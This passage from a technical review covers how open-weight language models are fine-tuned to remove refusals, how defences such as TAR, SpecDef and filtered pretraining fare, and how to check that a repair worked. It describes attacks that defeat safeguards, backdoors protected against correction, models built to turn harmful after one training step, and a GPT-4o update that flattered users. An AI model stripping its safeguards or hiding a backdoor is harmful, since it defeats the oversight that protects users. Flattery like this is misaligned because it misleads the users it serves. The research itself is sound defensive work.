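where ∇L_harmful is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the curvature of the loss on the data to be kept. Dividing by the curvature makes the model move mainly in directions that matter little for ordinary tasks. If the harmful gradient is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 100 and 1, the update is (0.01, 1). The exact curvature is too expensive to compute for a large model, so the method approximates it from a small number of trial steps, and it repeats the update three times.

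The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The correlations compare each model's losses, example by example, with the original's.

| Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (%) | 0.0 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| Loss on Dolly | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Score on school maths problems (%) | 76.4 | 60.2 | 75.1 |
| Correlation with original, harmful prompts | | 0.994 | 0.996 |
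| Correlation with original, Dolly | | 0.014 | 0.460 |

The repair clearly corrected the model's behaviour. But the correlation of 0.996 on harmful prompts is not evidence that the model returned to the same region, because the correlation was already 0.994 before the repair, when the model was answering a quarter of harmful requests.

A correlation between two models' losses ignores any shift that affects all the examples equally. Suppose the original model has losses of 8, 9 and 10 on three harmful texts, and the corrupted model has losses of 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is exactly 1, although the corrupted model assigns each text about 20 times the probability. The correlation shows that the same texts are relatively hard for both models to predict, which may have little to do with whether the models refuse.

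The correlation of 0.460 on Dolly is also hard to interpret as a partial return, because Dolly was the data for the new task and the repair was supposed to preserve what the model had learned from it. A correlation of 1 might have meant that the repair had erased the fine-tuning altogether. Neither figure describes the weights between the models.

The researchers also compared the shape of the loss landscape around the original and fine-tuned models. They shifted each model's weights slightly in two directions to form a grid, calculated how the loss curved at each point, and correlated the two patterns. For a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, the patterns differed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general instructions. With LoRA, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning preserves the structure of the landscape for harmful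 content.

But two separate basins can have the same shape. In the one-weight landscape (x² − 1)², the curvature is 8 at both minima, and the curvature around one mirrors the curvature around the other. The researchers' formula discards the sign of the correlation, so on a small enough grid it would give a difference of almost 0% between the minima at −1 and +1, even though a barrier of height 1 separates them.

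Other results in the same paper suggest that the restored models were not as safe as the originals. When an attacker forced the answer to start with a few compliant words, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the restored model 63.0%, so by this measure the repair undid only about half the damage. In Qwen, the repair raised the VISAGE score from 21.1 to 56.1, which means the restored model was safe over a wider surrounding region than the fine-tuned one. That region could be part of the original's safety basin or separate from it.

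### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports the barriers between the original, corrupted and restored versions of one language model. Chen and colleagues came closest, with lines from an original model towards its fine-tuned versions, but they did not include a restored model. Measuring all three barriers would take fairly little compute, particularly with LoRA. If the original weights are W, the corrupted weights W + C and the restored weights W + R, the three straight lines between them are W + λC, W + λR and W + (1 − λ)C + λR. With 25 points on each line, the experimenter would have to test 72 models, since the lines share endpoints.

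On ordinary text, all three models should do well, so a rise in loss along any of the lines would indicate a barrier. On harmful requests, the line between the original and the restored model matters most, because both refuse. The other two lines each end at a model that complies, so behaviour must change along them. If the models along the line from original to restored also refuse, the two share a safety basin. If harmful answers become common partway along it, the restored model is in a separate safe region.

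The experimenter should measure the loss on refusals as well as the share of harmful requests answered, because right-or-wrong scoring can hide a gradual rise in loss. They would also need to check that the models in between still write coherent text, and compare any barrier with the baseline from harmless fine-tuning described earlier.

The result may depend on how the model is repaired, so it would be worth comparing low and high learning rates, imitation and preference training, and several random seeds. Two repairs for emergent misalignment would also be useful to compare. Fine-tuning on secure code and fine-tuning on health advice both suppress the broad misbehaviour, but they leave different amounts of the original fault. Measuring loss along the straight lines between the models' weights could show whether they also lead to different regions.

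The three models would probably share a basin on ordinary text, since brief fine-tuning seldom seems to reduce a well-trained model's general ability much. Whether they would share one for refusals is harder to predict, because a small change to the weights in a sensitive direction can remove refusals.

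## What does this mean for safeguards on open-weight models?

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can filter its inputs and outputs and withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People download it over three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and train the weights further. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

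A tamper-resistant safeguard is a safety property designed to survive harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning impractical.

### Why easy repair means easy removal

Safe and unsafe weights can lie close together. Ten steps of harmful training moved one language model out of its safety basin while largely preserving its other abilities, and a few dozen steps of training on good examples often restore a model's refusals. If no barrier separates the two sets of weights, the same path lets a defender restore the safeguards and an attacker remove them with little training.

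Suppose a single weight y controls refusals and has no effect on ordinary tasks, with safe behaviour at y = 1 and unsafe behaviour at y = −1. A defender repairing the model minimises (y − 1)², and an attacker minimises (y + 1)². At a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so either can start from the other's target value and get within 0.22 of their own in ten steps. A barrier in the loss on ordinary tasks would obstruct both, because both want the model to keep performing those tasks.

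In practice, an attacker needs dangerous technical material, which is harder to obtain than the examples of polite refusals a developer needs. But the attacker can make the last change to an open-weight model, because the developer can't make anyone install a repaired version. The developer of a closed model can always repair it again. Some developers of open-weight models also publish the weights from before safety training, so attackers can use those instead of removing the safeguard.

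Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by widening the region of weight space where the model stays safe, training against simulated attacks, moving the weights far from where they were when the model had the dangerous capability, and keeping the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

### Widening the safe region

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, make a model forget in a way that should survive small changes to its weights. They minimise

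max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, L_forget is low when the model has forgotten the unwanted material, and L_retain is its loss on the data it should keep. The shift δ stands for an attacker's retraining, and ρ limits its length. The training steps work like those of path-aware minimization, the backdoor repair described earlier, except that the temporary shift is in the direction in which L_forget rises fastest. This is roughly the same as minimising L_forget plus ρ times the steepness of its slope. If it works, the model sits on a plateau where all the nearby weights have forgotten too.

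Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, which scores about 65% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology before unlearning. NPO lowered this to 26%, close to the score expected from guessing, with or without the flattening. After one pass through 20 forgotten examples, the ordinary NPO model scored 43% and the flattened one 30%. After one pass through 60 examples, which takes at most 60 training steps, the ordinary model scored 63% and the flattened one 55%, so the flattened model had regained about three quarters of its lost accuracy.

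Flattening only lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 44% to 42%. The unlearning itself probably lowered it more, since models unlearned with a gentler method, RMU, scored 57%. The plateau also can't be made too wide. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01 and found that 0.1 interfered with the forgetting.

An attacker can also respond to a flatter landscape by taking bigger steps (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*). On the loss ½Ly², where L is the curvature, a step with learning rate η multiplies y by 1 − ηL. With L = 10 and η = 0.05, each step halves the distance to the minimum. If the curve is flattened to L = 1, each step covers only 5% of the remaining distance, but raising η to 0.5 makes each step halve it again.

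### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate the attack during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and runs two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful material for 64 steps. The outer loop then measures how unsafe the attacked model is, computes a change to the weights that would make it safer, and applies that change to the weights from before the attack. Tracing the effect of such a change through every step of the attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions and internal activity on ordinary text close to what they were.

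The choice of outer loss matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over the possible next words, and this eventually held for the whole simulated attack. TAR thus looks for starting weights from which the attacker's usual fine-tuning paths lead to a high plateau in the loss landscape.

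Tamirisa and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called TAR, then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks to recover its hazardous knowledge of biology, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2% accuracy on questions testing that knowledge, compared with 64.9% for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and 70.5% for one with no defence. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

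The average overstates the defence's strength, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30% or below, but four brought it to between 60% and 68%, close to the undefended score. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning and some learning rates not used in its training. The gain was smaller for refusals. After attacks, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

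Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) have also scaled back their claims. In the first version of their paper, they described a safeguard that lasted for "thousands of steps" and reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the final version, they claim that it lasts for hundreds of steps.

### Moving away from the old weights

If the dangerous capability sits at a particular place in weight space, a developer could try to move the model so far away that retraining it to return there would take too long. Standard bounds on gradient descent support this idea up to a point. Rosati and colleagues use one in which the number of steps needed grows with the square of the product of curvature and distance to the solution.

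The distance in this formula is measured to whichever solution the attacker reaches, which needn't be the old weights. Many settings of a large network would serve an attacker equally well, so moving the model away from one may not move it further from the others. Rosati and colleagues add that pretrained models already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and that earlier methods designed to maximise the distance proved ineffective.

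The image classifiers described earlier resisted retraining fairly well after weight distortion, though they lost some accuracy. In language models, distance alone predicted resistance poorly. The closest method to weight distortion that Rosati and colleagues tested is gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forgotten material while lowering it on the rest. It resisted retraining for only 50 to 90 steps at the three highest learning rates they tried.

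### Never learning the dangerous material

All these methods try to hide or remove something the model has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed texts about dangerous biology before training began. They first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of their filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

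They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the Circuit Breakers safeguard. A possible geometric explanation is that an unlearned model may still be close to the weights it had when it held the knowledge, whereas a filtered model never had such weights, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

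O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering, but their models were much weaker than others of their size. The stricter filter also discards many harmless documents. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit Breakers helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt.

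O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing much. Results are mixed even for knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and they think the details of the filter may matter.

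Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect that getting the data would be harder. The hazard benchmark they used, which has roughly 24,000 biology documents, was reportedly part of a project that cost over $200,000. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

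### What outside tests found

Rosati and colleagues retested several of these defences at different learning rates. The table shows how many training steps a model took to exceed 60% on the hazardous biology questions, or its final score if it had not done so after 510 steps.

| Defence | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
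| NPO | 51% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with flattening | 46% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 31% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining | | | 48% | 126 |

TAR appears to succeed at the lowest rate, but it lasted only 126 steps at five times that rate. Flattening barely extended how long NPO lasted at the middle two rates. It added 17 steps at the highest rate, where results also varied more between runs.

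The 126 steps for the filtered model are hard to reconcile with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported, because they used a learning rate of 0.00002, between the last two in the table. The test may explain part of the difference. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. If Rosati and colleagues used the full set, some of the rise could come from the model learning to take the test rather than learning biology. Even so, the 10,000-step result does not guarantee that filtering will withstand that much fine-tuning.

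In *TamperBench*, the broadest outside test of refusals, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to direct manipulation of a model's internal activity. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered general ability by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

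Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the prompt tricks people use to get round refusals, averaged 0.84 and did the most harm in 14 of the 21 models. Full fine-tuning on harmful data and LoRA were close behind, averaging 0.82 and 0.81. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage but still weakened safeguards.

Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Safety training did not consistently help. Qwen3 chat models were slightly harder to corrupt than their base versions, but Llama 3 chat models tended to end up slightly more harmful than theirs, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. Larger size did not help either. In a smaller set of trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, compared with 0.83 for the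 eight-billion-weight version.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the score on a demanding general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from not following the requested answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

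Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the most that outside testers have seen is several hundred. *TamperBench* did not test models trained on filtered pretraining data, so its results apply to refusals and not to knowledge the model never learned.

### What such defences can guarantee

Failed defences don't prove that a better one is impossible, so Rosati and colleagues asked what a defence that slows down training could achieve in principle. They considered trapping the attacker in a bad minimum, increasing the distance to a solution, and increasing the curvature of the loss. They rejected bad minima because these are rare in large networks, very hard to find deliberately, and escapable with noisy training. Increasing the distance fails for the reasons above, so curvature is the only remaining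 option of the three.

A steeply curved loss forces the attacker to use tiny steps, because larger ones overshoot and wreck the model. Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, multiplies the strongest directions in a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. As with the earlier ReLU unit with weights of 10 and 0.1, the output stays the same but training becomes unstable at a lower learning rate, and if the factor is large enough, no learning rate is usable.

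With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to reteach hazardous biology to a protected Llama model broke the model, after about 13 steps on average, at all five learning rates tested. Training a protected model to comply with harmful requests did not always break it at that multiplier, but did every time at a multiplier of a million. Adding the defence hardly changed general ability, even with a multiplier of a billion. On these figures, SpecDef is by far the strongest defence that developers can add to a finished model.

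But Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this defence, and a broad class of similar ones, by making the model larger. For a small model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took a model about four times the original size, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million took one about ten times the original size. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold therefore meant the attacker's model had to be only two and a half times larger, so a stronger setting adds little protection against someone who knows this method.

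The proof covers defences that slow down training without changing the model's outputs. It doesn't cover filtered pretraining, because no rearrangement of the weights can supply facts that the model never learned. But no one has proved that a filtered model needs any minimum amount of retraining.

### Can a barrier stop an attacker?

A loss barrier stops a model that trains in small steps on the loss that has the barrier, but an attacker can change both the step size and the loss. A high learning rate can carry the model over the barrier, as in the one-weight landscape, and different training data can change the landscape. If crossing the barrier damages the model's general ability, the attacker can try to restore that ability by training on ordinary text, which is freely available.

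The attacker can also keep trying, and the safeguard has to withstand every attempt. If each choice of settings had only a 10% chance of working, and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 40 attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. Someone with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need to cross a loss barrier at all, and both Tamirisa and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues leave such attackers out of their analyses.

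So a barrier can make an attack harder but probably can't prevent one. It is more useful against accidents. Someone adapting a model for customer service will probably use standard settings and stop when the model does the job, and has no reason to look for a way out of the safe region. *TamperBench* describes a defence that helps only in this situation. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without it.

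### Does resistance to attack also block correction?

Gradient descent works the same way whatever the intentions of the person running it, so a safeguard can distinguish an attack from a correction only by the data or the direction of the change. SpecDef does not distinguish them, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents training on all kinds of data. A hospital could not adapt a protected model to its records, and someone who found a backdoor in the model could not train it away, without first undoing the protection. That would be as hard for them as for an attacker.

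TAR is more selective because it simulates attacks only with chosen harmful data and is designed to preserve the model's other abilities. But its objective rewards good performance on ordinary text, not the ability to keep learning from it. The risk of blocking a correction is greatest when the fault concerns the protected subject. If a model wrongly refuses to discuss infectious diseases with doctors, the training that would fix this may closely resemble the training the safeguard was built to resist. Filtered pretraining interferes least because it doesn't hinder further training. The correction only needs data on what the model is missing, or documents in the prompt.

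The same techniques could also protect a fault. Open-weight models often pass through several hands before they reach a user, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for one party to slip in a backdoor. That party could in principle then apply SpecDef or a version of TAR to preserve the backdoor. Corrective fine-tuning would fail for the same reason that harmful fine-tuning fails on a well-protected model. A user who didn't know about the protection might mistake the model's resistance to change for a sign of quality.

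## How can one check that a repair worked?

No standard procedure exists for checking a repair. O'Brien and colleagues found it hard even to compare earlier fine-tuning attacks, because models, data, batch sizes and other settings varied from paper to paper. The six steps below are a synthesis of the available evidence, ordered roughly from the fewest resources required to the most. If the fault still appears in the second step, the repair has failed, and the later steps are useful only for finding out why.

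### 1. Fix the measure, the reference and the pass mark

The tester first chooses a fault measure, which scores the fault itself (backdoor success, for example), and then a reference model. If a sound original exists, the fairest reference is a copy of it given the same corrective training, because such training changed even the undamaged GPT-2. If the fault was there from the start, the reference has to be a never-corrupted control, a comparable model trained without the bad data.

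How strict the pass mark can be depends on how many tests the tester can run. If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no harmful answers. The tester should write down the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, with two barrier formulas, several datasets and many learning rates to choose from, some combination will probably make the repair look good.

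A repair also needs a minimum score for general ability, since a broken model can't do anything harmful very well. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine the two requirements in a score for unlearning:

score = (fall in hazardous knowledge − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous knowledge − guessing)

The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 70% of questions on hazardous biology correctly, 45 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Circuit Breakers lowered this by 44 points, to 26%, and general ability by one point, so it scored (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. TAR lowered hazardous knowledge almost as far, to 28%, but general ability fell by 38 points, so it scored 0.09. Separate pass marks for hazardous knowledge and general ability are safer still, because a single score lets a large improvement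 in one make up for a moderate loss in the other.

### 2. Test the behaviour

The test inputs should include ordinary examples held out from the corrective training, examples with the trigger, and counterfactual examples that change one feature at a time. Only the counterfactual examples showed that Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned image classifiers still relied on the box.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) found that multiple-choice tests often overstate how well a model has forgotten something, because they don't measure its answers to open-ended questions.

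Even a test with the attacker's own trigger can miss a remaining backdoor. Min and colleagues took classifiers that had been cleaned of a backdoor and trained a small network to alter each image slightly, so that the cleaned classifier would respond to the altered image as a copy that had relearned the backdoor responded to the original. On images with the trigger, these alterations raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 66 percentage points without changing the cleaned classifier's weights. The same alterations had little effect on classifiers that had never had a backdoor.

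A search for inputs that bring back the fault can wrongly suggest that a repair failed, because the input itself can supply the missing information. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised a test on hazardous biology. They then searched for an opening string that helped this copy answer seven of the questions. Adding the string before every question raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not been trained on the answers. By their estimate, a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the right answers to more than half of the 1,300 questions.

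If the fault appears on a fair test input, the repair has failed, whatever the weights look like. Passing the test shows only that the current model handles the tested inputs correctly. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of querying can show how a model will behave after further training. The proof considers two successive layers that compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ and W₁ with AW₁ leaves every output unchanged, so queries cannot distinguish the two versions. But the versions learn differently, and someone can choose A so that a single training step on a harmless example makes the model produce a particular forbidden answer.

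Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to behave well at first and badly after one such step. Until that step, the models passed the standard tests for privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests. Because the researchers created these faults deliberately, the experiments show that hidden faults are possible, but not that ordinary repairs leave them behind. Good behaviour cannot rule such faults out, so the remaining checks cover the weights, the internal activity and the effect of more training.

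### 3. Interpolate to the original and to the corrupted model

After checking whether the hidden units need realignment, the tester draws two straight lines in weight space, one from the restored model to the original and one from the restored model to the corrupted model. The tester should plot ordinary loss and the fault measure separately along each line. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* uses 16 evenly spaced points on each path. Extra points near the ends would catch narrow ridges there.

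The same study measures the barrier in two ways, as the largest rise above the worse endpoint and as the average rise over the whole path. Together they distinguish a narrow ridge from a broad one. For example, a triangular spike 8 units high that covers a tenth of the path has a maximum of 8 but a mean of only 0.4.

If loss on ordinary data stays low along the path from the repaired model to the original, the two models share a basin on that data. This is evidence of a return only if a barrier separated the corrupted model from the original. A barrier between the repaired and original models suggests that the repair ended in a new basin, provided the barrier is higher than those produced by harmless fine-tuning.

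The fault measure should stay low along the whole line in weight space from the repaired model to the original. On the line from the repaired model to the corrupted one, the fault must return at some point, and how soon it does is the important result. The tester should read the fault plot together with the loss plot, because a broken model between the endpoints may also show no sign of the fault.

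### 4. Measure how much of the corruption remains in the weights

Let c be the corruption, meaning the corrupted weights minus the original weights, and let r be the restored weights minus the original weights. The dot product c · r multiplies each entry of one by the matching entry of the other and adds up the results. Then

remaining share = (c · r) / ‖c‖²

new movement = √( ‖r‖² − (c · r)² / ‖c‖² )

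Suppose the corruption moved the model 10 units from the original, the restored model is 6 units from the original, and the dot product of these two displacements is 30. The share of the corruption that remains is 30/100 = 0.3. The restored model is therefore still 3 units from the original in the direction of the corruption, and √(36 − 9), or about 5.2, units from it at right angles to that direction.

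These figures show that the repair reversed 70% of the corruption's movement along its original direction. The repair also moved the weights in directions the corruption had not used, so it did not simply retrace the corruption's path. The overlap between the two movements is too large to be chance, because in a space of millions of dimensions an unrelated movement would be almost exactly at right angles to the corruption.

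The same numbers give the distance from the restored model to the corrupted one, √(100 + 36 − 60), or about 8.7. If the fault returns 40% of the way along the line in the previous step, it returns about 3.5 units from the restored model.

However, the remaining share does not show how much of the fault is left. In the backdoored image-and-language adapter that Yang and colleagues repaired, the directions responsible for the backdoor made up only 3.4% of the squared size of the attacker's change. Removing just those directions eliminated the backdoor but would leave a share of about 0.97. The opposite repair, which removed everything else, would leave a share of only 0.03 and the backdoor intact.

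An average over the whole network can also hide a problem in one layer. Suppose the corruption has length 8 in one layer and 6 in another, for a combined length of 10. If the repair completely reversed the change in the first layer, a total remaining share of 0.3 would mean that 83% of the second layer's change remained. The tester should therefore calculate the share for each layer.

Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with the fault. If the bad data and the corrective data both consist of short chat answers, training on either could move the weights in a similar way. Giving the original model the same corrective training and measuring its overlap with c shows how much overlap to expect without the fault. If that model's share is 0.1, only the remaining 0.2 of the example's 0.3 needs explaining. Even a share of zero doesn't prove that the repaired model returned to its original basin,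 because the new movement could have carried it into another one.

To connect changes in the weights to a subject, one can measure how sensitive the model's loss on texts about that subject is to each weight. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) does this by averaging the squared gradient, before and after unlearning, over the texts to forget, texts on neighbouring subjects and general text. When Ataee and Triantafillou used DPO to make Llama 3.1 8B forget hazardous material, the sensitivities changed by 7.6% on that material but by 17.8% on neighbouring subjects, where accuracy had fallen by only 6.6%. The method can therefore reveal side effects that barely show up in behavioural tests. But they stress that a large change does not prove the knowledge was removed, since the model may only have suppressed or rerouted it.

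### 5. Inspect the mechanism where it is known

If researchers already understand the circuit behind the damaged ability, they can check whether its components have returned to their original functions. Chhabra and colleagues used cross-model activation patching, which runs the same sentence through two models and copies one component's activity from the first into the second. They copied attention patterns, head by head, from a GPT-2 model trained on clean sentences into the original model. The original's preference for the correct name grew, so the training had made those heads better at their task. A tester could copy attention patterns from a repaired model into the original in the same way. If copying in one head's pattern weakens the preference for the correct answer, that head is probably still damaged.

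For most faults, nobody knows the circuit behind them, so the tester has to search for differences between two models, which is called model diffing. Many model diffing tools learn a dictionary of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, which makes it easy to spot a feature that only one of them uses.

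It isn't always clear whether fine-tuning created such a feature. Barez and colleagues describe a way to check, which starts with a dictionary for the base model and adapts it in stages, first to the base model on the fine-tuning data, then to the fine-tuned model on the base data, and finally to the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning.

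Ordinary crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning was narrow and changed little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) puts more weight on the directions that differ between the models. In ten models with known changes, including false facts and emergent misalignment, it found features that caused the new behaviour. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) points out that crosscoders have a more basic limit because they assume the difference consists of separate linear features. They could miss a change in when a model uses an ability it already had.

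Simpler comparisons can also reveal what fine-tuning taught a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activity to exaggerate what it had learned. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the random texts had nothing to do with finance.

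They gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases with five questions to the models. An agent without the clues identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. *Diff Mining* (2026) does something similar using only the output scores, ranking the words that fine-tuning has made more likely across many texts.

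A tester checking a repair should first compare the original model with the corrupted one. If this comparison doesn't reveal the fault, finding nothing in the restored model means little. If it does, and the restored model shows no trace of the fault, that is evidence that the repair worked, but not proof. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much fainter. When half the data was unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training, although some models had still learned most of the false facts. Developers often mix ordinary text into a repair to preserve general ability, so a fault could survive without leaving a readable trace.

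A trace can also be harmless. Corrective training on refusals will leave traces of its own, and a model may still recognise a trigger without acting on it. The tester can investigate these differences in the final step.

### 6. Run a relearning test

The tester retrains a copy of the restored model on a small amount of the bad data to see how fast the fault returns, and gives a never-corrupted control exactly the same training. The tester must isolate the copy, because the test deliberately recreates the fault, and should delete it afterwards. Siddiqui and colleagues consider an unlearned model resistant if its accuracy on the forgotten data rises no higher than the control's. The tester should score both models on examples left out of the retraining, as they did.

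Without a control, a tester can mistake new learning for recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before anyone had written about these authors, so it had no knowledge of them to recover, yet the training improved its accuracy on questions about other authors in the set. The researchers attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the questions.

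One simple measure is the restored model's rise minus the control's. If backdoor success goes from 5% to 45% in the restored model and from 3% to 8% in the control, the excess is 40 − 5 = 35 points. *UNO* (2025) makes a similar comparison for image generators. On a set of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control did, but results differed greatly on other datasets.

Rises in score are hard to compare when models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving a model after each pass of unlearning, then comparing methods at points where their scores were nearly equal. When this isn't practical, evaluators should report the final scores next to the rises.

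The result of a retraining test can depend heavily on the settings. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains on 10% or 30% of the forgotten data at three learning rates, records the highest score on the rest, and averages three runs. It also retrains on 1,000 ordinary instructions. Ordinary data is worth including because Pal found that a model can resist one kind of retraining and be vulnerable to the other. Feng and colleagues add that relearning usually takes fewer examples when their format matches that of the unlearning data, so the tester should try more than one format.

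A weak attack can make a poor safeguard look effective. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster with an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Replacing the defence's default settings with better ones lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defended model in the same comparison. Their search for the strongest attack also needed a limit on how much ability the model could lose. When they removed this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on a general test, down from 59%, so it might not have been much use to an attacker.

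A model may relearn slowly because the repair changed almost nothing or because it broke the model, so slow relearning alone doesn't show that a repair worked. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B produced by different methods meant to make it forget hazardous material. In three of them, unlearning had changed almost nothing, and retraining raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points because the knowledge was still there. Three others had collapsed and gained at most 1.2 points. The five that had forgotten something and still worked regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points, so a ranking based only on resistance to relearning would have placed the six failures above them.

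If the restored model relearns the fault no faster than the control across several random seeds, datasets and training budgets, the fault is probably no easier to bring back than it would be to create. Faster relearning shows that some trace of the fault remains, but not where it is or whether the restored model shares a basin with the corrupted one.

### Tampering as a test of untried prompts

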